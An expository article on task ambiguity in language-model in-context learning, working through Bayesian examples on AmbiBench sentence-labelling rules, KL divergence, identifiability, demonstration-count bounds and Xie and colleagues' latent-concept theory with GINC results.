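# Task Ambiguity and Latent Task Inference in In-Context Learning

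## How a prompt conveys a task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task it picks up from its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to the numbers that make up the model. If a user types three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, the model will usually give the French for the fourth. The prompt never includes the word "translate", so the model has to infer the task from the examples. A few examples or a short instruction often fit more than one task, which researchers call task ambiguity. They describe the task behind the examples as latent, meaning hidden, and use probability theory to work out how far a prompt reveals it.

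### Predicting text and following prompts

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "so long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To produce text, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The model is a neural network with adjustable numbers, usually called weights. Models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of them.

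Developers set those weights in training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next word throughout a large body of text, and after each wrong prediction the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. Three more stages usually follow. Instruction tuning uses instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has labeled one as better. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

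A model responds to a prompt by continuing it, and pretraining alone does little to make it treat a prompt as a request. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures of early GPT models. One model responded to the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Each output is a sensible continuation of some document, but not the one the user had in mind. Developers introduced instruction tuning to fix this.

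A prompt can contain an instruction, demonstrations and a query. An instruction describes the task in words. A demonstration is an example input together with its output. The query is the new input, for which the model must supply the output. A prompt with a few demonstrations is called few-shot, and one without any is called zero-shot. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) use a prompt with no instruction, only the demonstrations "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" followed by the query "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". In a biography, "Marie Curie was" could just as well lead into "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw", but here the two demonstrations point to nationality.

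Here, "task" means a rule that gives the right output for each input, or a probability for each possible output where more than one is acceptable. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) likewise define a task as a function from inputs to outputs. They point out that theorists have mostly studied prompts that contain only demonstrations, whereas prompts in practice mostly describe the task. Developers write standing instructions that precede the user's input, users add their own instructions, and demonstrations of long assignments take a lot of effort to supply.

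Task descriptions also leave details unspecified. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. A person would not know from this request what format the table should have or what to include, and might still be unsure after careful clarification.

### How GPT-3 brought in-context learning to notice

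That paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI had already tried giving GPT-2 tasks through the prompt, but the results were poor, with 4% accuracy on the factual questions in Natural Questions. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a model must store many skills in its weights before a prompt can elicit them, so larger models might do better. They tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one demonstration, and with as many demonstrations as fit in its 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2% across the three conditions, with no change to the weights.

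Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so a language model also gives probability to longer continuations that make good English. Brown and colleagues recast the test as filling in a blank and put solved examples in front of it. Accuracy reached 86.4%, against 76.2% without demonstrations. A single demonstration gave 72.5%, worse than none, and they suggest that models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The version without demonstrations also used a different layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples. Still, a few dozen solved blanks can hardly have taught GPT-3 much English, and they more likely showed what sort of answer the test required.

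Both limits have since eased. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning first appeared at around 100 billion parameters, and the size it requires keeps shrinking. Jurafsky and Martin report that current models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. *Nested Learning* (2025) recounts that the term "in-context learning" originally covered any language model that takes up a new task from examples or instructions, and that later work often restricted it to Transformer networks trained on next-word prediction. The original definition suits this subject, where instructions matter as much as examples.

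"Learning" is a slightly odd name for this process because, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, only the context and the network's temporary activations change, and whatever the model picked up is gone when the conversation ends. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training.

### Two rules that fit the same demonstrations

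A small example from AmbiBench shows the problem of ambiguity. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced this set of sentence-labelling tasks to measure how well people and models identify the intended task. One family of sentences follows the pattern "The duck is in the canyon". The subject is one of ten animals or ten human occupations, and the place is one of ten outdoor or ten indoor locations, which makes 400 possible sentences. The type of subject and the type of place are each chosen at random with even odds.

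Suppose a prompt contains two demonstrations, "The duck is in the canyon" labeled X and "The researcher is in the museum" labeled Y, followed by the query "The researcher is in the meadow". Under the animal rule, a sentence gets X if it mentions an animal and Y otherwise. Under the outdoor rule, a sentence gets X if it mentions an outdoor place and Y otherwise.

| Sentence | Label in the prompt | Animal rule | Outdoor rule |
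|---|---|---|---|
| The duck is in the canyon | X | X | X |
| The researcher is in the museum | Y | Y | Y |
| The researcher is in the meadow | none (query) | Y | X |

Both rules reproduce both labels, but they give different answers for the query. The intended task is whichever rule the prompt's writer presumably had in mind. A model can know what ducks, researchers and meadows are and still have no grounds for choosing between the rules. Tamkin and colleagues distinguish this from the more familiar case of an ambiguous input, such as "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". There the task is clear (work out whose phone it is) but the sentence lacks the necessary information, whereas the meadow sentence is clear and only the task is uncertain.

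Considering only two rules is a simplification. A third, "X for any sentence of fewer than thirty characters", fits both demonstrations equally well. Hardly anyone would consider it, because prompt writers seldom mean such things.

### Bayes' rule on the example

Bayes' rule combines that kind of background judgement with the evidence in the prompt. It has three ingredients. The prior is the probability of each task before the prompt's evidence counts. The likelihood of a task is the probability that the labels in the prompt would have come out as they did if that task were the right one. The posterior is the probability of the task once the evidence is in:

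posterior of a task = (prior of the task × likelihood of the task) ÷ (the same product, summed over all tasks)

The division only makes the posteriors add up to one. In this simple version, the likelihood covers only the labels and takes the sentences as given, which assumes that the writer did not choose the sentences with a particular rule in mind.

Suppose the animal rule and the outdoor rule are the only candidates, each with a prior of 0.5, and the writer mislabels sentences 10% of the time. Under either rule, the duck sentence's label X has probability 0.9, and so does the museum sentence's label Y. Each rule therefore has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the posterior stays at 0.5 for both. The demonstrations would count heavily against a rule such as "X for humans", but they don't help choose between these two.

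The third demonstration is "The hiker is in the meadow", with the label X. Tamkin and colleagues complete one of their sample prompts with this sentence because it has an outdoor setting but no animal. The label X has probability 0.9 under the outdoor rule and 0.1 under the animal rule, where it would be a labeling error. Multiplying each by the rule's previous probability of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the posterior of the outdoor rule rises from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Another demonstration on which the rules disagree would raise it to almost 0.99 if the label again fit the outdoor rule, or return it to 0.5 if the label were mistaken.

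The same arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. When two rules disagree about a demonstration, it multiplies the odds by 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1) in favor of the rule that fits. When they agree, the odds stay the same. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.9 for the animal rule, or odds of 9 to 1, is therefore undecided after the hiker demonstration. The strength of a prior can be measured by how many demonstrations on which the rules disagree it takes to cancel it. Instructions can enter the calculation through the prior. Nguyen and colleagues model a description as a prior over tasks, because it carries information about the task without being an example of it.

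The Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the least expected error, averages the rules' predictions for the query, weighting each by the rule's posterior probability, without having to commit to one rule. With only the first two demonstrations, the probability of X for the researcher in the meadow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Adding the hiker raises it to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Xie and colleagues write a model's prediction for a prompt as an average of this form over all the tasks that could have appeared in its pretraining data. Experimenters can compare a trained model's behavior with this average, whether or not the model computes it.

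### Evidence per demonstration

How fast demonstrations should identify the rule depends on how much evidence each one contributes on average. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so each demonstration that separates the rules shifts the log odds by a fixed amount. If the outdoor rule is true, a right label adds the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and a wrong label subtracts the same amount. Nine in ten labels are right, so the average contribution is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76.

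This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951. If P gives the probability of each label y under the true task and Q gives its probability under a rival, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log [P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

with the sum running over the possible labels. (For outcomes on a continuous scale an integral replaces the sum, as in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback Leibler information*.) The divergence is the average evidence per observation for the true task over the rival. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two tasks give every label the same probability.

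The divergence can differ between the two directions, so it is not a true distance. For example, one writer might apply the outdoor rule without error while another slips on 10% of the labels. If the careful writer produced the labels, each demonstration adds only about 0.1 to the log-likelihood ratio in that writer's favour, because the careless writer would usually have produced the same label. If the careless writer produced them, the first slip rules out the careful writer, so the divergence is infinite.

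When sentences are drawn at random, as in AmbiBench, the animal rule and the outdoor rule disagree on half of them. Each demonstration then adds an average of about 0.88 to the log-odds for the right rule, so ten bring the expected log-odds to 8.8, or odds of about 6,600 to 1. But if every sentence puts an animal outdoors or a person indoors, the divergence is always zero, and adding demonstrations doesn't change the odds.

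Research on in-context learning therefore has to answer two questions about prompts like this one. The first is when the demonstrations and instructions in a prompt favour the intended task over every rival. The second is what a trained model outputs when they do not, as with the input about the researcher in the meadow.

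## When a prompt fails to determine the task

A prompt is ambiguous about its task when more than one task fits all its demonstrations and instructions. Two tasks differ if they give different outputs for at least one possible input. "X if the place is outdoors" and "Y if the place is indoors, X otherwise" are the same task in different words, because every place in the AmbiBench sentences is either indoors or outdoors. If the labels contain no errors, a task fits when it reproduces all of them. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, use the standard term "version space" for the set of tasks that fit. If the writer sometimes mislabels, demonstrations never rule a task out entirely, and ambiguity depends on how much posterior probability remains on tasks other than the intended one.

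Instructions can be ambiguous in the same sense. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who tells a recommendation system that they enjoy tennis articles. The user may follow professional tennis or want to improve their serve. Adding a few sample articles might not show whether they also want satire about tennis.

### Origins in meta-learning

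The term "task ambiguity" comes from few-shot meta-learning, in which researchers train a system on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. In *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) called task ambiguity a critical challenge for the field because a few examples may not contain enough information to determine the task, even with the best possible prior.

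Finn and colleagues tested their method, which can draw several different classifiers from the same examples, on photographs of faces. The task was to recognise faces with a particular pair of attributes, given five photographs that shared three attributes and five negative examples. Three pairs explained the ten labels equally well. The standard method always produces a single classifier, so it found one of the three tasks. The new method found 1.94 on average, with an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 89.0% for the standard method. A task counted as found if at least one sampled classifier matched it better than it matched the other two, so the score doesn't show whether the classifiers appeared in sensible proportions.

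*Meta-learning Amidst Heterogeneity and Ambiguity* (2021) later used the term "task ambiguity" more narrowly, to mean having too few data points to infer the task. Tamkin and colleagues, who cite Finn and colleagues for the term, apply it whenever more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples. This broader definition is more useful for prompts, because some ambiguity remains no matter how many examples the writer adds.

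### Unclear inputs and missing skills

An unclear input can lead to predictions that look like those of task ambiguity. Given "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", a good predictor might split its probability for "her" between the nurse and the doctor, much as it does between X and Y for the researcher in the meadow. Adding demonstrations reveals the difference. Ten more solved pronoun puzzles would leave "her" as uncertain as before, whereas the single sentence about the hiker raised the probability of X for the meadow query from 0.5 to 0.82.

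A wrong answer can also come from a model that has found the task but cannot carry it out. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, describe a model as an interpreter that works out the task, followed by a solver that performs it. They don't claim that real models contain two such parts. In their analysis, prompting is reliable only under four conditions:

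- The system aims at the same output as the user.
- Some prompt exists that would produce that output.
- The user's prompts identify the task.
- The identifying information survives whatever processing the system applies to the prompt.

Only the last two concern ambiguity. If safety rules cap the probability that a medical model may assign to an emergency, the model will understate some severe cases even when the prompt is clear.

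One way to tell ambiguity from inability is to change the demonstrations and keep the queries the same. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment like this, in which the intended task was to pick the even number from a pair. The demonstrations [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit that task, but they fit "pick the first number" equally well. Given demonstrations like these, the model never gave the even number. With demonstrations such as [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, its accuracy on the same queries was 94%, so it was able to pick even numbers.

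### Too few demonstrations

The duck in the canyon and the researcher in the museum fit both the animal rule and the outdoor rule because the two rules agree on both sentences. Suppose that the labels are clean and the rules agree on a share r of the sentences the writer draws from. Then one random demonstration fits both rules with probability r, and n independent demonstrations all fit both rules with probability rⁿ.

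In AmbiBench r is 0.5, so five demonstrations fail to separate these two rules only 3% of the time. If the writer's sentences put animals outdoors or people indoors 95% of the time, five demonstrations fail 77% of the time and twenty still fail 36% of the time. Tamkin and colleagues write that more examples will gradually identify the feature if the features are "sufficiently decorrelated".

Their benchmark is slightly harder than this calculation suggests, because they also randomise which letter goes with which feature. The first demonstration then shows only which letter each rule would have to use, and it cannot separate the rules. Only the other four of five demonstrations can do that, so both features still fit the whole prompt about 6% of the time.

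### A more probable rival

A predictor may favor one task even when a prompt fits several. In one experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave people two labeled sentences and an instruction that left out the crucial category. On most tasks people scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When the intended feature was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), they scored 100%, although the presence of a proper noun explained the labels equally well. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a bias makes negation especially salient to people. The same bias would mislead them if the intended feature were the presence of a proper noun. The model that never picked the even number probably had a similar bias towards "first number", since an unbiased model should have picked the even number about half the time.

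Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is needed to overcome such a leaning. Suppose the writer means the outdoor rule, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the animal rule, and 10% of labels are wrong. The duck and museum sentences don't change the odds, because both rules give them the same labels. The probability of X for the researcher in the meadow is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the predictor gives Y, the wrong answer, a probability of 0.82. Adding the hiker demonstration only makes the odds even. A second correctly labeled demonstration on which the rules disagree makes them 9 to 1 in favor of the outdoor rule.

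The number of demonstrations the writer needs again depends on r. Cancelling the prior takes as much evidence as one correct label provides. Because one label in ten is wrong, a disagreeing demonstration provides on average only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of that evidence, so the writer needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 disagreeing demonstrations. Only a share 1 − r of all demonstrations are of this kind, so the average total is 1.25 ÷ (1 − r).

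| Share of inputs on which the rules agree (r) | Both survive 5 clean demonstrations | Both survive 20 clean demonstrations | Average number needed to cancel 9-to-1 prior odds, with 10% label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | about one in a million | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 25 |
| 1 | always | always | no number suffices |

### Rivals that agree on every possible demonstration

The last row of the table describes a writer whose sentences always put animals outdoors and people indoors. Because the two features are perfectly correlated, no demonstration changes the odds. Prior odds of 9 to 1 stay at 9 to 1, and the probability of X for the researcher in the meadow is 0.18 whether the prompt has two demonstrations or two thousand. The prior alone determines the answer, so two predictors with opposite priors would give opposite answers to the meadow query indefinitely, even though both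 read the evidence correctly.

Researchers call a task non-identifiable when no number of further demonstrations from the same source could single it out. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the example of English verbs whose present and past tense forms are the same, such as "put" and "cut". A prompt containing only these verbs cannot show whether the task is to form the past tense or to copy the word. Tamkin and colleagues also count shortcut learning as a form of task ambiguity. If a watermark appears on all the training photographs of one kind of object, a classifier can label every training photograph correctly by detecting the watermark.

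It's hard to recognise this situation from the prompt. A writer with r = 1 always produces five demonstrations on which the rules agree, but a writer with r = 0.95 also does so 77% of the time. More demonstrations would eventually help if r = 0.95, but if r = 1 the writer has to add another kind of evidence, such as an instruction or a deliberately unusual sentence like the one about the hiker. Theorems about learning from ever more demonstrations usually assume that this problem doesn't occur. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), for instance, requires a positive Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations of every pair of tasks.

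Mguni and colleagues calculate how much error non-identifiability causes. In one of their examples, a patient's pain varies continuously from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale, so all severities within an interval of width 0.1 produce the same report. The best available estimate is the interval's midpoint, which has an average squared error of 0.1² ÷ 12, or about 0.0008. A more capable model or more training data would not reduce this error.

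They also prove a general version. If K tasks are equally probable and the information that reaches the solver carries at most B bits about which one the user means, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to

1 − (B + 1) ÷ log₂ K

whenever this is positive, provided that no single behavior serves two of the tasks well. With 1,024 tasks and five bits the expression is 1 − 6 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The result depends on B staying fixed as the prompt grows. That holds for the writer with r = 1, whose demonstrations never add information about which rule is right. Demonstrations that do separate the tasks would raise B, up to whatever the system can take in, and the floor would fall.

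### An intended task outside the candidates

In the remaining case, the intended task has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior stays at zero after any amount of evidence. Tong and colleagues note that the posterior cannot directly select a task that had no probability in pretraining.

Suppose the writer means "X for any sentence of fewer than thirty characters", but the predictor considers only the animal rule and the outdoor rule. The sentence about the hiker has 26 characters, so its label is X. This label raises the predictor's posterior for the outdoor rule to 0.9, and it predicts X for the researcher in the meadow. That sentence has 31 characters, so the correct label is Y, and the demonstration has made the predictor more confident of a wrong answer. If the writer then labels "The duck is in the museum" X, the label is evidence against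 the outdoor rule and for the animal rule, which is also wrong. A growing number of apparent labeling errors may be the only sign that the right rule is not among those the predictor considers.

A trained model can infer tasks it did not see in training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained small transformers to infer linear functions from examples. Each function multiplied each of ten input numbers by a hidden weight and added up the results. The ten weights corresponded to a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space, and during training the researchers drew them only from a cap around one pole.

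If a function's weights lie elsewhere on the sphere, a Bayes-optimal predictor with that cap as its prior can at best choose the closest weights inside the cap. Transformers trained on narrow caps also did badly outside them. But once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, or about 135 degrees with noisy outputs, the models performed about equally well on the whole sphere, including the region around the opposite pole. They beat the Bayes-optimal predictor outside the cap because they had not fitted the cap exactly. These were small networks trained on a simple family of functions, so the angles don't carry over to language models. Still, the experiment shows that a model's effective prior can include tasks that had zero probability in training.

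Tong and colleagues describe another way around a zero prior. A model might carry out an unfamiliar task as a series of familiar ones, for example by counting the characters in a sentence and then comparing the count with thirty. They assume the plan is given and bound how errors build up over the steps, but they don't explain how a model would find the plan.

### How many demonstrations are enough

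With clean labels and a finite list of candidates that includes the intended task, the calculation for two rules extends to any number of them. Liu and colleagues give the proof. Let N be the number of different tasks, and let δ be the smallest share of inputs on which any rival disagrees with the intended task. A random demonstration leaves a given rival standing with probability at most 1 − δ, so H independent demonstrations leave it standing with probability at most (1 − δ)^H. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. There are N − 1 rivals, so

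probability that any rival survives ≤ (N − 1) × (1 − δ)^H

To keep this probability below some small η, it is enough to have

H ≥ [ln(N − 1) + ln(1 ÷ η)] ÷ [−ln(1 − δ)]

With a single rival, δ is 1 − r and the bound on the survival probability is the earlier rⁿ. Liu and colleagues draw equal numbers of positive and negative examples and define δ from the average of the disagreement rates in the two groups. The same bound still follows because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean.

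For 1,000 tasks, δ = 0.5 and a 1% risk of failure, 17 demonstrations are enough. A million tasks would need only 27, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Reducing δ to 0.05 has a much larger effect, raising the requirement for 1,000 tasks to 225. When δ is zero, the denominator is zero and no number of demonstrations is enough. The prior doesn't appear in the formula because a clean label eliminates a rival, however probable it was. Noisy labels require a different argument, based on how much evidence each demonstration provides against each rival.

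The bound is conservative for two reasons. It adds up the survival probabilities of all the rivals, which counts them separately even when they survive together, and one demonstration often eliminates thousands at once. It also assumes every rival is as hard to eliminate as the closest one, although most disagree with the intended task far more often.

Liu and colleagues could compare the theory with exact counts because their rules were simple enough to list in full. Each rule combined conditions on a few of seven or eight attributes, each of which was low, medium or high. For rules of the form "at least three of these four conditions hold", a median of 41,537 rival rules still fit after five demonstrations, 660 after twelve and four after thirty. After 100 demonstrations, a single rival remained in one of their 48 test cases, and after 200 none remained in any.

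The number of demonstrations needed varied considerably, and 72% to 96% of that variation came from which examples were drawn rather than from the rule. For rules that required every condition to hold, positive examples were the first to eliminate nearly 90% of the rival rules, because a positive example confirms all the conditions, while a negative one shows only that some condition failed.

### Queries on which the surviving tasks agree

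For most queries, the prompt doesn't need to rule out every other task, because ambiguity affects an answer only when the remaining tasks give different answers to the query. After the duck and the museum sentences, the animal rule and the outdoor rule are both still possible, but both give X for "The duck is in the meadow". The two rules give the same answer for half of the 400 sentences.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) gives an exact criterion for when demonstrations determine the answer to a query. They do so if and only if any two candidate tasks that give different answers to the query also give different answers on at least one demonstrated input. For linear tasks, the query must be a linear combination of the demonstrated inputs. For example, the total price of one apple and one pear determines the price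 of two apples and two pears, but not the price of one apple.

If the animal and outdoor rules are the only candidates, the sentence about the hiker is enough to settle the meadow query. With many candidate rules, choosing the shortest sufficient set of demonstrations is much harder. Alpay and Alakkad prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

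Demonstrations can determine the answer to a query well before they determine the task. In the test cases of Liu and colleagues, the median number of demonstrations needed to determine the answer ranged from 7 to 21, depending on the type of rule, compared with 14 to 52 to determine the rule. Among the cases where the demonstrations eventually eliminated all rival rules, 82.4% of the test queries had only one possible answer before the rule was certain. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the intended rule, since several rules that fit the demonstrations may give the same answer.

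## In-context learning as inference over latent tasks

Counting the rules that fit a set of demonstrations requires a list of candidate rules, and judging how likely each one is requires a prior. A language model is given neither, but Xie and colleagues proposed that it learns both in pretraining, because predicting text from many kinds of document requires working out which kind the current one is. They built a mathematical model of such text and proved conditions under which demonstrations lead to the right answer in that model. Other theorists have since extended the result to finite numbers of demonstrations and to tasks that are rare in the training data.

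### Documents from a mixture of concepts

In this model, every document has a hidden variable that Xie and colleagues call its concept. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and then produces the tokens with a hidden Markov model. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step, and each state emits a token. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the biography concept makes a nationality likely to follow a name and an occupation likely to follow a nationality.

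The concept stays the same throughout a document, so earlier sentences help to predict later ones. A network that minimises its prediction error therefore has to estimate the concept from the text so far, although nobody trains it to learn from demonstrations. If the network fits the training distribution exactly, its prediction for a prompt is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

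with the sum running over all concepts. The last factor is the posterior. This is the same weighted average that combined the animal rule and the outdoor rule, with concepts in place of rules. If the posterior concentrates on the concept that generated the demonstrations, the model answers the query as that concept would.

Exact fit is a strong assumption, because a prompt doesn't look like a training document. Xie and colleagues generate a prompt by fixing one concept and drawing n independent demonstrations from it. Each demonstration has k tokens, the last of which is the output, and a delimiter such as a line break separates it from the next. In a biography, an occupation would follow "German", but in the prompt the next demonstration begins with "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, including the right one. A network could predict ordinary text very well and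 still be wrong about sequences like these, which almost never appear in its training data. The jumps also mean that the classical theorems about posteriors don't apply to prompts, because those theorems typically assume that the data are independent or come from one of the distributions under consideration.

### Why a rival loses weight exponentially

The main argument is easiest to follow without the jumps. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) assumes that the parts of a prompt are independent once the task is fixed. The posterior odds of a rival task t against the true task t* are then a product:

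odds = [π(t) ÷ π(t*)] × [p(instruction | t) ÷ p(instruction | t*)] × [p(query | t) ÷ p(query | t*)] × ∏ [p(xᵢ, yᵢ | t) ÷ p(xᵢ, yᵢ | t*)]

Here π is the prior, and the last product runs over the n demonstrations, each with input xᵢ and output yᵢ. The other three factors don't change as the writer adds demonstrations. The logarithm of the last product is a sum of n terms, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches −KL(t*‖t). After many demonstrations the product is therefore roughly

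exp(−n × KL(t*‖t))

Any positive divergence eventually overcomes any prior odds, and a rival with half the divergence takes twice as many demonstrations to remove.

In the model of Xie and colleagues, a concept generates the whole demonstration, so the likelihood covers the inputs as well as the outputs. For example, the input "Albert Einstein was" favors biographies over recipes before the word "German" appears. In AmbiBench, the two rules applied to the same sentences, so only the labels counted as evidence.

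*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) solves a simpler version in which each document has one of D topics and each topic assigns a fixed probability to every word. The weight of a wrong topic falls exponentially with the number of words, at a rate equal to the divergence between the right topic and the wrong one. The number of words needed to identify the right topic is therefore proportional to log D. The number of examples needed to identify a rule from a finite list, when the labels are clean, depends on the number of rules in the same way.

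Tong and colleagues checked the exponential decline on arithmetic modulo 17, where the latent task is to add, subtract or multiply. Some demonstrations fit more than one of these tasks. For example, 2 and 2 give 4 under both addition and multiplication. When the demonstrations did identify the task, errors fell rapidly as the prompt grew, both for an exact Bayesian predictor and for five transformers trained from different starting weights.

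### The distinguishability condition

Xie and colleagues then bring back the jumps. For a concept θ and the true concept θ*, they define

r(θ) = (1 ÷ n) × log [p(prompt | θ) ÷ p(prompt | θ*)]

so that θ enters the prediction with a weight of its prior times exp(n × r(θ)). For the true concept this exponential is always 1. For a rival it goes to zero if r(θ) settles at a negative number.

In a hidden Markov model the state carries over from one demonstration to the next, so the demonstrations in a prompt are not independent. The delimiter limits this dependence. Only a few states can emit it, so seeing it almost resets the process, and whatever dependence remains can change the likelihood of each demonstration only by a bounded factor. In the limit of many demonstrations, these factors leave

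r(θ) < −(KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ) + ε_start + ε_delim

KLⱼ is the average divergence between the true distribution of the j-th token and the rival's prediction for it, given the tokens before it. The term ε_start covers the unusual way in which demonstrations begin, and ε_delim covers the jumps at the delimiters. The concept θ* is distinguishable if, for every rival,

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

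By Theorem 1, if θ* is distinguishable, the model's most probable output approaches the most probable output under θ* as the number of demonstrations grows. The model's error rate then approaches the lowest any predictor could achieve. The theorem also requires that θ* is one of the concepts in the training mixture, that every transition is possible under it, and that the demonstrations start in a fairly ordinary way.

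Suppose each token contributes 0.5 to the divergence and the two error terms add up to 4. A six-token demonstration contributes only 3 and fails the condition, and adding more demonstrations of that length doesn't help, because each brings another jump. A ten-token demonstration contributes 5, a surplus of 1. The rival's weight then shrinks by a factor of at least about 2.7 per demonstration, to less than one part in 20,000 after ten demonstrations.

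In-context learning can still work when the condition fails, because the error terms are worst-case bounds, which can be large. The term ε_start is log(1 ÷ c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of starting in any given state. With 100 hidden states, c can be at most 0.01, so ε_start is at least 4.6, and a delimiter that is equally common under all concepts only adds to the error. Two tasks that differ by 0.88 per demonstration, like the animal and outdoor rules with 10% label noise, would fall far short of the condition, although Bayes' rule separates them within a few demonstrations when there are no jumps. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, assume a divergence above a similar threshold and note that longer demonstrations help to reach it.

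Xie and colleagues tested this effect of length on GPT-3, using LAMBADA passages of 200 to 300 characters as queries. Five demonstrations of the same length gave 69.8% accuracy, and five of 500 to 600 characters gave 70.7%, even though the longer ones resembled the queries less. Repeating the five short demonstrations to lengthen the prompt gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. The direction of these results agrees with the theory, but the differences are under two percentage points.

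### Concepts that demonstrations cannot separate

Some rival concepts will usually violate the condition. If concepts vary continuously, for instance, some will always have almost the same transition probabilities as θ*. Two further theorems show that such rivals cause little error, because a concept that is hard to distinguish from θ* also makes similar predictions.

The argument bounds only the average divergence per token. If a rival violates the condition, its total divergence from θ* over the k tokens is at most ε_start + ε_delim, so the average is at most about (ε_start + ε_delim) ÷ (k − 1), which is small when demonstrations are long. However, the model has to predict only the last token of the query, and the rival could differ from θ* on that token while agreeing on all the others.

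Theorem 2 excludes this by assuming that a small change in the concept affects the distributions of all tokens to a comparable degree. The resulting bound includes a factor for how unequal the effects are. Theorem 3 drops this assumption and instead gives the query a random length between 2 and k tokens, so the error is an average over positions. The demonstrations still have a fixed length, and Xie and colleagues leave this mismatch with the query's random length to future work.

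In both theorems, the limit of the error rate with many demonstrations exceeds the best possible rate by at most

g⁻¹(C × (ε_start + ε_delim) ÷ (k − 1))

where C is a constant and g⁻¹ converts a divergence into an error rate. Xie and colleagues describe this excess as shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/k. For small values, though, g(δ) is close to δ² ÷ 2, so g⁻¹ behaves like a square root and the bound shrinks more like 1/√k. Halving the guaranteed excess therefore takes demonstrations about four times as long.

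### The GINC simulations

To test whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial corpus called GINC. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a table gives the token for each pair. For example, "Einstein" and "nationality" might give "German". Each of the five concepts is a different set of transition probabilities between properties, and the concepts are equally probable. The corpus has 1,000 documents and about ten million tokens. Prompts contained up to 64 demonstrations of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens each, and the correct answer was the most probable token under the true concept.

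Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens it was as follows, for vocabularies of three sizes:

| Network | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

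A larger vocabulary makes the hidden state easier to identify, because different states are less likely to emit the same token. A wrong answer in GINC can therefore come from misjudging either the state or the concept, so the posterior over concepts can't be inferred from accuracy alone.

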